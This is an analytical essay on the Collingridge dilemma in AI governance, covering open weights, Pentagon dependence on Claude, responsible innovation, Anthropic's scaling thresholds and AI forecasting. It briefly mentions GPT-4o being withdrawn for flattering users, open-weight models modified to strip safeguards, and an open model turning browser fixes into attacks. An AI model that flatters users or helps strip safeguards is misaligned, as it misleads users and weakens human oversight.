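Whether a developer can correct an AI model depends largely on who holds its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Some companies keep the weights on their own computers and let customers use the model over the internet. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what such a host can do, including monitoring use, cutting off a customer, updating the safeguards and withdrawing the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that a host can give a fix to all its users. Carmakers, by contrast, have to recall cars one by one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users too much.

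That is close to what Collingridge wanted, but only for harms that the host company notices and wants to correct. Flattery is quick to spot, while a gradual loss of skill among users might take years to show. The power to correct also belongs to the company rather than to the people affected. Tran therefore asks whether evidence of a problem can reach a body with the authority to order a correction, and whether a workable alternative still exists when it does. The international indicators Tran examined mostly do not measure either of these things.

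### Released weights

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies or make anyone install an update. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have modified thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. As an argument for releasing weights, it says that the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the leading ones. Releasing weights can therefore bring both of Collingridge's dates forward. More people can look for harms, so they may find them sooner, but on the day of release the developer loses the power to withdraw the model.

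The time that open-weight (downloadable) models take to match closed (hosted) ones is a rough measure of how long a dangerous ability can be controlled. Epoch AI, a research group, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the gap in cyber capabilities was six to seven months in October. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that the British government's AI institute had put that gap at four to seven months.

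If a dangerous ability first appears in a hosted model, people may have about half a year to discover it and prepare before anyone can download a model that has it. Developers can extend that time by testing a model internally before they release it. But half a year is short for legislation. The period for objecting to a change in the AI Act's computation threshold can alone last that long.

AI can also make other technologies harder to correct, because publishing a fix can endanger everyone who has not yet received it. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users.

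### Dependence

Even when a company is able to withdraw a hosted model, users' objections can make it difficult to do so. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users complained so strongly that the company restored the older model for paying customers within days.

The US military had similar trouble on a larger scale. Anthropic won a $200 million defence contract in July 2025, and its model Claude became the first the Pentagon approved for classified networks, according to Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026). In early March 2026, after a dispute over Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred the company's products. The military got six months to phase Claude out because it was already widely embedded in military systems (Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply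 chain risk* (2026)). Two weeks later, a senior official said it would take more than a month just to start replacing the tools used in operations in Iran (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)).

Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports that some military users put off switching, and others prepared to go back to Claude once the dispute was over.

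On this evidence, an AI system can become hard to remove within eight months of a contract. But the 18-month estimate came from users, and people who like a product have a reason to say that replacing it will be slow. Some thought Claude was better than the alternatives, which doesn't mean they couldn't manage without it. The case also tests only the power side of the dilemma, the difficulty of changing a technology once it is entrenched, because Hegseth was responding to a dispute over contract terms and not to a newly discovered harm.

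Organisations can reduce this kind of dependence beforehand. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends independent fallback systems, staff who keep the skills to work without the AI, and tested procedures for switching over. All of these cost money while the AI is working well, as Collingridge would have expected. An essential public service that leaves a cloud provider without such preparation may face the work Tran describes: rewriting its applications, moving large amounts of data, rebuilding its customised models and retraining its staff, all without interrupting the service.

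### Rivalry

Collingridge's point about competition applies to governments as well as companies. Shen argues in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma’s Policy Dimension* that rivalry between states adds a policy dilemma to the technological one. Governments restrict trade, investment and data in the name of national security, which makes it harder for regulators to learn from other countries, so evidence of harm may arrive later. A government that thinks it is in a race also has a reason not to act on that evidence, because restricting its own companies could help a rival.

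Rivalry may sometimes lengthen the control window instead. Chinese companies make many of the leading open-weight models. If American chip controls slow these companies' releases, as Moonshot fears will happen to its own, a dangerous ability that first appears in a hosted American model will take longer to reach a model that anybody can download.

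## Can a technology be steered without predicting its effects?

Because people can't reliably predict a technology's effects, Collingridge preferred technologies that let them correct their mistakes easily. Other researchers have since tried to influence technologies while designers are still deciding what to build. They mostly share his distrust of forecasts, but they think designers will make better choices if they have discussed several possible futures with users and critics, even if none of those futures comes about.

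### Three programmes

Between 1972 and 1995 the US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment, whose staff reported on the likely effects of new technologies and left the design to engineers. In the Netherlands in the 1980s, Arie Rip, Johan Schot and their colleagues began to develop *constructive* technology assessment, which makes assessment part of the design work. In later projects on nanotechnology, a researcher would interview people across an industry, then write a few scenarios of how the technology might develop, including how companies, regulators and campaigners might react to each other. She would then bring some of the people she had interviewed together to argue about the scenarios. Before building a factory to make a film containing nanoparticles, a food packaging company might learn at such a workshop that supermarkets would never stock it.

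This mainly addresses the information horn, because the packaging maker hears objections that it would otherwise have heard only once the product was in the shops. It helps with the power horn only if the maker has not yet committed itself. Schot and others therefore also recommended small protected trials, such as the electric car trials that some European towns ran in the 1990s, in which makers and drivers could learn from each other before anybody had invested much.

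David Guston and Daniel Sarewitz, two American scholars of science policy, proposed a similar "real-time" assessment in 2002. From 2005 Guston ran a research centre at Arizona State University that put the idea into practice under the name anticipatory governance. For foresight, the centre wrote scenarios and asked scientists whether they were plausible. For public engagement, it helped organise a forum in March 2008 at which 74 citizens at six American sites discussed technologies for enhancing the human body. For integration, it put social scientists to work inside laboratories.

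Guston has compared anticipation to exercise, since someone can build strength by lifting weights without predicting what she will one day need to carry. On this view, preparation is useful even if it doesn't reveal harms any earlier, because it helps people respond faster once harms appear. A legislature that has done some of the work in advance may be able to act within a control window that would otherwise be too short.

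Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten set out a framework for responsible innovation in 2013, drawing on their work with British research councils. They wanted scientists and funders to anticipate what else might happen, include people from outside the project, examine their own assumptions and motives (reflexivity), and be able to change course because of what they learn (responsiveness). Only responsiveness bears directly on the power horn. Genus and Stirling find that writers on responsible innovation invoke Collingridge mostly when they discuss the information horn.

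### The balloon and the laboratories

The best-known trial of responsible innovation took place in a British project called SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering), which studied whether particles in the upper atmosphere could cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Its engineers wanted to fly a balloon one kilometre up, tethered by a hose, and pump water through the hose. The test would have done hardly any harm, but people objected because it was a step towards a balloon about twenty times as high, spraying particles that would alter the climate.

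The research councils withheld the money for the test until a panel had reviewed the project, an arrangement called a stage gate. The panel had five criteria: safety, compliance with existing regulations, how the scientists would explain the project's purpose, how they would keep its possible future uses under review, and how they would find out what the public thought. In June 2011 the panel was broadly satisfied on the first two and wanted more work on the rest. In September the councils postponed the test, and campaigners called for them to cancel it. The project's leader, Matthew Watson, cancelled the test in May 2012. He cited the lack of rules for geoengineering and a patent application by people connected with the project, which had raised worries about conflicts of interest. The laboratory work and computer modelling continued.

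SPICE shows that funders can delay an experiment for reasons other than safety, at a stage when stopping is easy. It is weaker evidence that the stage gate works, because the patent seems to have mattered a good deal to the final decision and none of the five criteria was about patents. Owen and Macnaghten also helped to design and run the review that they and Stilgoe later presented as a case study. SPICE barely faced the power horn of the dilemma, because a small, publicly funded project with no customers has few people to defend it.

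Erik Fisher tried a more modest approach in the 2000s. He spent about three years in an engineering laboratory at the University of Colorado, regularly asking the researchers what they were deciding, what they were considering, what alternatives they had and what might follow. He later coordinated a programme that placed doctoral students in about twenty laboratories in several countries, usually for twelve weeks each. Some of the researchers changed the materials they used or how they disposed of waste, and some thought differently about the purpose of their research. Fisher reported that the questions did not hinder the science and sometimes improved it.

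The laboratories had agreed to take part, so they were probably more open to such questions than most. The visitor who asked the questions also recorded whether anything had changed, and it is hard to know what the researchers would have done without the visit. Most of the changes were small. A graduate student can choose a safer chemical but has no say over what the sponsor does with her results.

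Consulting the public can affect larger choices. In *Responsible innovation and irresponsible stagnation*, the physicist Richard Jones discusses a series of British public dialogues about nanotechnology held between 2005 and 2008. He writes that they influenced funding decisions and argues that they improved some. In one dialogue, people preferred tools for preventing disease and diagnosing it early to devices that would find and treat it automatically, and a research council took this into account when it invited proposals. Jones is sympathetic to such dialogues, and we can't know what funders would have decided without them. Still, citizens influenced what scientists would study before the field had become entrenched.

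### Google Glass

These programmes all need some idea of what would count as a harm. Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek, two philosophers of technology, argued in 2019 that this idea can change. They describe a moral version of Collingridge's dilemma, in which people who judge a technology early must use their present values, which the technology may alter, while those who judge it late will use values it has already altered.

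Their case was Google Glass, spectacles with a small camera and display. Google began selling it to early users in 2013 for $1,500 and stopped selling it to consumers in January 2015. Kudina and Verbeek studied YouTube comments about the device and found that people meant different things by privacy. Being filmed by a stranger without noticing is a different worry from what a company might do with the recording. Kudina and Verbeek concluded that people were working out what privacy meant to them by thinking about the glasses, and that ethicists could study this as a technology first comes into public view. That is after the design stage but before mass use, so it may fall inside the control window.

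The study shows that a new device can draw out several meanings of an old value, which is a narrower claim than its authors' theory. The commenters chose to comment, most had probably never worn the glasses, and the comments come from a short period. To show that the value had changed, someone would have to question the same people before the device arrived and again after they had lived with it. If there was a shift, it didn't favour the product. Some bars and restaurants banned the glasses, and people coined a rude name for those who wore them.

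If values do change, a review panel can't settle a question permanently. A second panel would have to consider it again after people had used the technology, and the two might disagree without either having made a mistake.

### Objections

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann attacked the foresight in these programmes in a 2007 article on the ethics of nanotechnology. He complained that ethicists begin by saying, for example, that if nanotechnology one day lets people connect their brains to computers, society will face a certain problem, then drop the "if" a few sentences later and treat the problem as urgent. He thought this wasted scarce ethical attention and made the technical promises seem more believable than they were. The fear of "grey goo", in which self-copying nanobots eat the biosphere, fits his complaint well. Jones thinks this scenario is very unlikely in the coming decades and wonders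 whose purposes such talk serves.

Another philosopher, Rebecca Roache, replied that a ban on speculation would leave research without ethical guidance, and that even far-fetched cases can teach people something about their values. Nordmann seems right about the slip from "if" to "then", but people can keep the "if" in view and still think about the future. By 2014 he held a similar view himself. Genus and Stirling report that he wanted people to look for alternative scenarios and technical options instead of complete knowledge of the future, which is close to what happens at a constructive-assessment workshop. His complaint also goes out of date quickly. In 2007 an ethicist who worried about AI speeding up AI research would have been a fair target for it, but by 2026 evaluators were trying to measure how much AI sped up that research.

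Genus and Stirling complain instead that the literature on responsible innovation mostly neglects accountability and power. A scientist can examine her motives in private without answering to anyone, and organisers can invite the public to discuss a project after others have made the main commitments. Genus and Stirling see the same fault in European Union policy, which tends to treat all innovation as good. Officials start with the technologies that established interests are already pursuing and then point to social problems these might help to solve, instead of starting with the problems.

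SPICE is a partial reply, since the research councils could refuse to fund the project. But that power came from their control of the money, not from the four dimensions of responsible innovation. A company could run an excellent public consultation, reflect carefully on the results and carry on as before. It would have failed on responsiveness, but nobody outside the company could make it change.

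Jones draws what he considers the hardest objection from the economist Friedrich Hayek. The argument is that nobody can know enough to steer innovation, so entrepreneurs should try things and let the market show which ones people want. He replies that people influence a market in proportion to their money, which is why it neglects the diseases of poor countries. Markets also reflect the wishes of customers better than those of bystanders, such as people who objected to being filmed by Google Glass but were never going to buy it.

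Participation may also be too slow for AI if a panel has to judge each new model. Eleven months passed between the SPICE panel's meeting and the final decision about one balloon, and leading AI companies release new models every few months. But participants can instead help write rules that can also apply to later models. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about a thousand Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them, and then trained an experimental model on the results. Genus and Stirling's complaint still applies, because Anthropic was free to ignore what the public told it.

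### Sandboxes and state capacity

A regulatory sandbox lets a company try a new product on a limited scale under a regulator's supervision. Britain's financial regulator opened the first well-known one in 2016. The EU AI Act requires member states to provide them for AI. Companies that follow the agreed plan in good faith are exempt from administrative fines but remain liable for harm to others.

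Sandboxes address the information horn by letting the regulator see a product in use before it spreads. They suit harms that show up quickly in a small group, such as a loan-scoring system that turns down too many women. A trial with a few hundred users over six months would not reveal a gradual loss of skill, or what happens when millions of people rely on the same system. Most of the evidence on sandboxes also doesn't show whether regulators find problems any sooner. For example, economists at the Bank for International Settlements found in 2020 that firms entering the British sandbox went on to raise about 15 per cent more capital.

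Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to prepare for advanced AI before they choose rules for it. They assume that AI could transform society within about ten years, and that nobody yet knows how best to govern it. They also assume that competent institutions take a long time to build, so a government that waits for certainty may find that it has left itself too little time. They reject both leaving the matter to the market and imposing strict precautionary rules now. (They discuss the second approach under the heading of "anticipatory governance", although Guston's version has more in common with their own proposal.)

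Governments would require AI companies to report on their work, protect employees who disclose dangers, share information with allies, and learn to test models before release. They would also write definitions that officials can update without a new statute, and publish voluntary standards for protecting model weights. Reporting and whistleblowing address the information problem. Having legal powers ready partly addresses the power problem, because a government would not have to begin a long legislative fight just when companies and their customers had most to lose.

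Winter and Bullock say that these measures would impose only negligible burdens on companies and that taxpayers would bear the costs. That is plausible for whistleblower protection but much less so for mandatory testing before release, which could delay a product worth billions. More seriously, they don't say what evidence should move a government from preparing to acting. Without an agreed trigger, companies can always ask for another study, and the technology becomes more entrenched while officials carry it out. Flexible powers also pass to the next government, which may want to use them for other purposes.

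### Safeguards tied to thresholds

Several AI companies have set triggers for safeguards. A company names a dangerous capability in advance, tests its models for it, and says which safeguards it will have in place by the time a model has it. This doesn't require predicting when a model will reach that capability. The approach resembles the SPICE stage gate, except that the company runs the gate itself.

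According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023, and eleven other companies had adopted similar ones by early 2026. Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time, though a clause let it relax those safeguards if a competitor was moving ahead without equivalent ones. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause. It argued that if one careful company stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. It also said that because reaching a threshold could have been so expensive, the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one, which is a concern for anyone designing a trigger.

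One threshold in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The company can meet it in either of two ways. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or it could "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate, meaning two years' progress in one. If a normal year made training nine times as effective, a doubled year would make it 81 times as effective (9 × 9). The normal rate is the one Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and the new rate must also be double the fastest it has sustained without such help. It must also be plausible that automated research, and not just more staff or chips, accounts for much of the doubling.

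Anthropic had rewritten this threshold more than once that year. Before February, the next research threshold was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and Anthropic had promised that when it reached that point, it would make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Williams and Freund note that the February version replaced this threshold with one based on faster progress and dropped the promise. Anthropic may have had good technical reasons for the changes, but a threshold constrains a company less if the company can move it when its models get close.

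### What happened when Anthropic met its threshold

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to private data, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold by mid-July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not yet". On 10 November Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

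Counting expectations is a sensible response to the information horn. As Zinner explains, the research behind faster progress is already over by the time the progress shows up on a benchmark. Eight days earlier, Anthropic had admitted to investors that it had failed in the past to notice an acceleration until afterwards. But outsiders can't easily check an expectation. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. It also removed forecasts about future models from what METR could publish, saying they could help competitors.

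Dropping the pause may have made Anthropic more willing to declare the threshold met, as the company had predicted. Its approaching stock-market listing is another possible explanation, since a company selling shares can get into legal trouble for failing to disclose an important risk. This one case isn't enough evidence to tell the two explanations apart.

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to slow down. The company planned to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats, including suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. It also planned to pursue ambitious security research, examine its models more systematically for bad tendencies, improve its own attempts to break its safeguards, and publish its findings for outside review. Some of this work had begun well before the announcement. According to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic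 reached its goal for testing safeguards on 6 October. The harder demands, such as a strong argument that neither malicious insiders nor the models themselves will cause a catastrophe, are recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

The company did slow down somewhat. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that it had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each leading model before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei said that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better defences against misuse (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic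 announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

These delays should not be attributed to the threshold. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents them as voluntary first steps towards legislation he wants, and he had called for slower progress in September, before Anthropic declared the threshold met. The policy's measures for this threshold include neither a delay in training nor a waiting period. At most, whatever convinced Anthropic that it would meet the threshold may also have convinced Amodei that the company should slow down.

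People disagree about how much difference the delays will make. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. He thinks his model slightly understates the effect. Both could be right, since a six-week delay can set one company back against its rivals without slowing the field much. Using the same model, Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, which he considers helpful but far too little.

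Amodei has proposed that the law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend. Lifland estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. The law would also take the decision away from the company. But to decide whether 90 days was enough, the agency would need the kind of evidence that Anthropic has so far kept private, and staff who could understand it.

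## Can AI forecasting and simulation reveal effects early enough?

An agency deciding whether to hold back a new AI model for 90 days would want to know how people would use it and what effects that would have. Collingridge rejected forecasting because he thought nobody could predict a technology's effects early enough, but he was thinking of human forecasters. AI systems now predict world events about as well as the best people do, and researchers use language models to simulate how thousands of people would answer a question.

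People may ask early on what an AI system can do, when some further ability will arrive, how people will use it, or what that use will do to society. Collingridge's claim was only about the last two questions. An engineer in 1908 could have measured a car's top speed, and perhaps guessed the top speed of cars in 1920 fairly well, without learning anything about the smog that cars would later cause.

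### Abilities and dates

Testing can fairly easily show what a finished model can do in a field where answers can be checked. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark run by Epoch AI, consists of very hard mathematics problems. When it launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 per cent. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, rounded to 98 in OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Such results go out of date quickly, and nobody could work out from either score who would use the models or for what.

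Predicting when an ability will arrive is harder. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* grades the first 38 questions to resolve from a 2022 tournament of 169 experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests). The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025, and the subject experts gave it 8.6 per cent. Participants expected too much of green hydrogen and of machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Across all the questions, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a rule that continued the current trend.

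Forecasts of AI one year ahead have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* grades 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, on their predictions for the end of 2025.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
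| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters were close on most tests of AI ability, but they underestimated revenue, which is a rough measure of use, and overestimated public concern. Their revenue forecasts were too low even though they expected faster AI progress than almost anyone. The survey had given them an out-of-date revenue figure to start from, but Epoch AI estimates that a correct one would have raised even an optimistic forecast to only about $19 billion.

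The AI Futures Project, a small research group, makes longer-range forecasts and revises them in public. It is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published in April 2025. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure the pair later raised to about 75. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the three had barely changed their forecasts and felt somewhat more confident in them.

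Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it historically had. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used that estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at under 4 per cent. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development.

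METR had found it plausible that Anthropic's progress had already doubled by mid-July, so in August the forecasters may have assigned a low probability to something that was already happening inside one company.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a June 2026 survey about artificial general intelligence. The term roughly meant AI that can do at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical work in desk-based occupations, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert expected it in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The definitions differ, and METR's estimate came out after the survey, but a legislator who consulted both groups would have heard dates about two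 decades apart.

### AI against the best human forecasters

The main comparison is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Some of its questions come from data series on subjects such as armed conflict and share prices, and others come from prediction markets. The institute grades answers by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 per cent for an event that happens scores 0.09, and a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25.

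The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gives an early ranking in which GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081, where lower is better. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* later extended the trend in a straight line and projected that AI would draw level in November 2026. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July, a few months earlier than projected.

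Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores all come from one exercise in 2024. This is a fair objection, because the institute has to extrapolate to compare those scores with newer systems, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026. But a live contest, reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), supports the same conclusion. Ten professional forecasters at the prediction site Metaculus competed with a team of the ten best bots and won by 0.26 points a question, well within the range of luck (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

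AI forecasters appear to have roughly caught up with the best human forecasters, but that standard is less impressive than it may seem. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price on market questions, and *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of 527 forecasters, human or AI, had reliably beaten that price. A system could therefore score well by copying the market price. Superforecasters can also be badly wrong about AI, as the 2022 group was about the olympiad gold.

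The main benefit of AI forecasting may be the number of forecasts it can produce. An AI system can estimate the chances of 5,000 possible side effects of a new product overnight and do it again the following week, which a team of ten people can't do. But it still needs questions, and on ForecastBench someone has already chosen which ones are worth asking and how to resolve them.

### How people will use AI

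*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports forecasts from 339 experts of how much people will use AI. Their typical forecast for 2030 is that AI will assist with 18 per cent of American work hours and that 15 per cent of adults will turn to AI for companionship every day. Nobody can check these forecasts for several years, and regulators who wait until 2030 to see whether the companionship figure was right will find out after the habit has formed.

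Simulation could in principle give an answer sooner. A researcher describes a person to a language model, asks it to answer as that person would, and repeats this across a population. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations of 1,052 American adults, built from two-hour interviews conducted by an AI. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5. When the model knew only a person's age, race and similar facts, it matched 60.4 per cent of their survey answers, hardly better than always picking the most popular answer (59.3 per cent). With interviews and other survey answers, it matched 72.8 per cent. When the people themselves were asked again two weeks later, they gave the same answer 79.5 per cent of the time.

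That is a good result for opinions, but the extra information didn't help with the economic games that participants also played for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. The simulated people behaved more like textbook profit-seekers than the real ones did.

Predicting how people will use a new product is more like the games than the survey, because it means predicting how they will behave when something changes. A simulation might give the correct share of households that recycle, say 60 per cent, but predict very poorly how many more would start if the council charged them for rubbish.

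Li (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether simulations that give realistic answers also predict the effects of interventions well. Three language models simulated the participants in an experiment on 59,508 people in 62 countries. Li found only a weak link between realism and predictive accuracy, and choosing the most realistic model or prompt could even make the predictions worse. Two more experiments, on 20,785 people, showed the same pattern, and the mismatch was larger for what people did than for what they thought.

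*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) describes a more encouraging test, in which GPT-4 predicted the results of survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects and matched or beat those of human forecasters. It did about as well on unpublished studies that could not have been in its training data. Its predictions of field experiments, which take place in ordinary life, were much less accurate. The effects of living with a chatbot for a year are also harder to predict than an answer given a minute after reading a paragraph.

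Simulated populations are also too uniform. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) compared simulated Singaporeans with real survey respondents and found that the simulation's averages were moderately accurate but its opinions varied too little. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) found that models asked to play individual Europeans rely on general assumptions about their countries. This is a serious weakness when looking for harms. If a companion chatbot suits most users but makes 2 per cent of them badly dependent, a simulation could get the average right and miss the 2 per cent entirely.

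The method is improving, but it is not much better than ordinary statistics. A system described in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 76.8 per cent for a conventional statistical model. The questions came from the same families of surveys that its developers had used for training, so they barely tested whether the system could predict responses to an unfamiliar technology.

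### Call centres

Social consequences can be hard to establish even after they should have appeared. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that AI would leave customer support jobs "totally gone" (Sellers, 2026, *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*). ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so by late 2026 there were four years of evidence.

According to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, the world's call centres employed 5.3 per cent fewer people than at their peak in December 2023. Employment was lower than a year earlier in only the last eight of the company's 70 quarterly readings, which go back to 2009.

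The Philippine industry's own figures, however, show that its contact centres and related services added about 60,000 workers in 2025 and employed 1.68 million (The Straits Times, *AI was supposed to kill this industry*, 2026). South Africa's outsourcing industry added 26,346 jobs serving foreign clients in its 2025/26 financial year, its best result since 2018 (Mzekandaba, *GBS sector stands firm amid jobs crunch, AI wave*, 2026).

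Both sets of figures could be accurate. If the world had 10 million call-centre workers at the peak, a 5.3 per cent fall would be 530,000 jobs, and the Philippines could gain 60,000 without making much difference to that fall. The global decline also started in rich countries, so companies may have closed call centres there and moved some of the work to cheaper places.

It is harder to tell how much of this AI caused. Revelio Labs compared call-centre employment with other office work in middle-income countries. The two used to move together, but after ChatGPT's release call-centre employment stalled or fell while other office work kept growing. This is consistent with AI replacing call-centre workers, although anything else that hit call centres at about the same time would leave the same pattern. Rogelberg reports in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore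 labor* that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, thinks AI is fuelling the industry's expansion. Growth in the Philippines doesn't settle the matter either, because companies there might have hired even more people without AI. Ammachchi (2026) points out in *The Philippine Paradox* that the country's revenue from these services is still rising while job growth slows, which is what one would expect if each worker were handling more calls.

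Anyone who predicted in 2023 that call-centre employment would fall by 5 per cent was right, but nobody can yet tell whether AI caused the fall. To find out, researchers would need something like a comparison of similar companies that adopted chatbots at different times. Four years of wide use have not been enough to settle the question, although Collingridge assumed that a technology's effects become plain once it is widely used. The difficulty of knowing those effects, which is the information horn of his dilemma, may therefore last longer than he thought.

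### Can better forecasting answer Collingridge?

Collingridge objected that people can't list all the possible outcomes early on, and more accurate probabilities for the listed outcomes don't help with the rest. A superb forecaster in 1908 would not have warned of the smog that car exhaust later caused, because nobody knew enough chemistry to ask whether exhaust could cause it.

Language models partly address this problem, because they can write questions as well as answer them. The Cassi system already breaks a question into smaller ones before it makes a forecast. A model asked to list everything that might go wrong with a companion chatbot would surely include dependence, which novelists and psychologists have written about for years. It would probably miss a harm that depended on an undiscovered mechanism, as smog did. AI forecasters should therefore help most with effects that follow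 from familiar human behaviour. Even then, a long list is useful only if the model gives the real dangers higher probabilities than the thousands of things that won't happen.

The models also learn from data that predates the technology. A simulated teenager of 2030 is based on what people wrote about teenagers who grew up without AI companions. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) similarly acknowledges that its tests of simulated individuals don't show that the method would work on future interventions, because they use old studies. GPT-4's success with unpublished experiments is some evidence that models can handle new cases, but those experiments tried new messages on people whose lives had not changed.

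Forecasts can also change what they predict. Kokotajlo and colleagues tried to make *AI 2027* accurate, and they also hoped it would start a conversation about how to steer towards a better future. If governments act on such a warning and nothing terrible happens, the forecast will look wrong. This makes forecasters harder to grade, but it is a weak reason to reject forecasting as a means of control, because the purpose of a warning is to prevent harm. Forecasters can partly solve the grading problem by stating conditions, as the AI Futures Project does when it assumes no deliberate slowdown. But if a slowdown happens, nobody will learn whether the forecast was right.

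Outsiders sometimes can't see the best evidence. For example, Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative about the company's acceleration. A regulator could get the same private access as METR, but other forecasters would still have to take the conclusion on trust.

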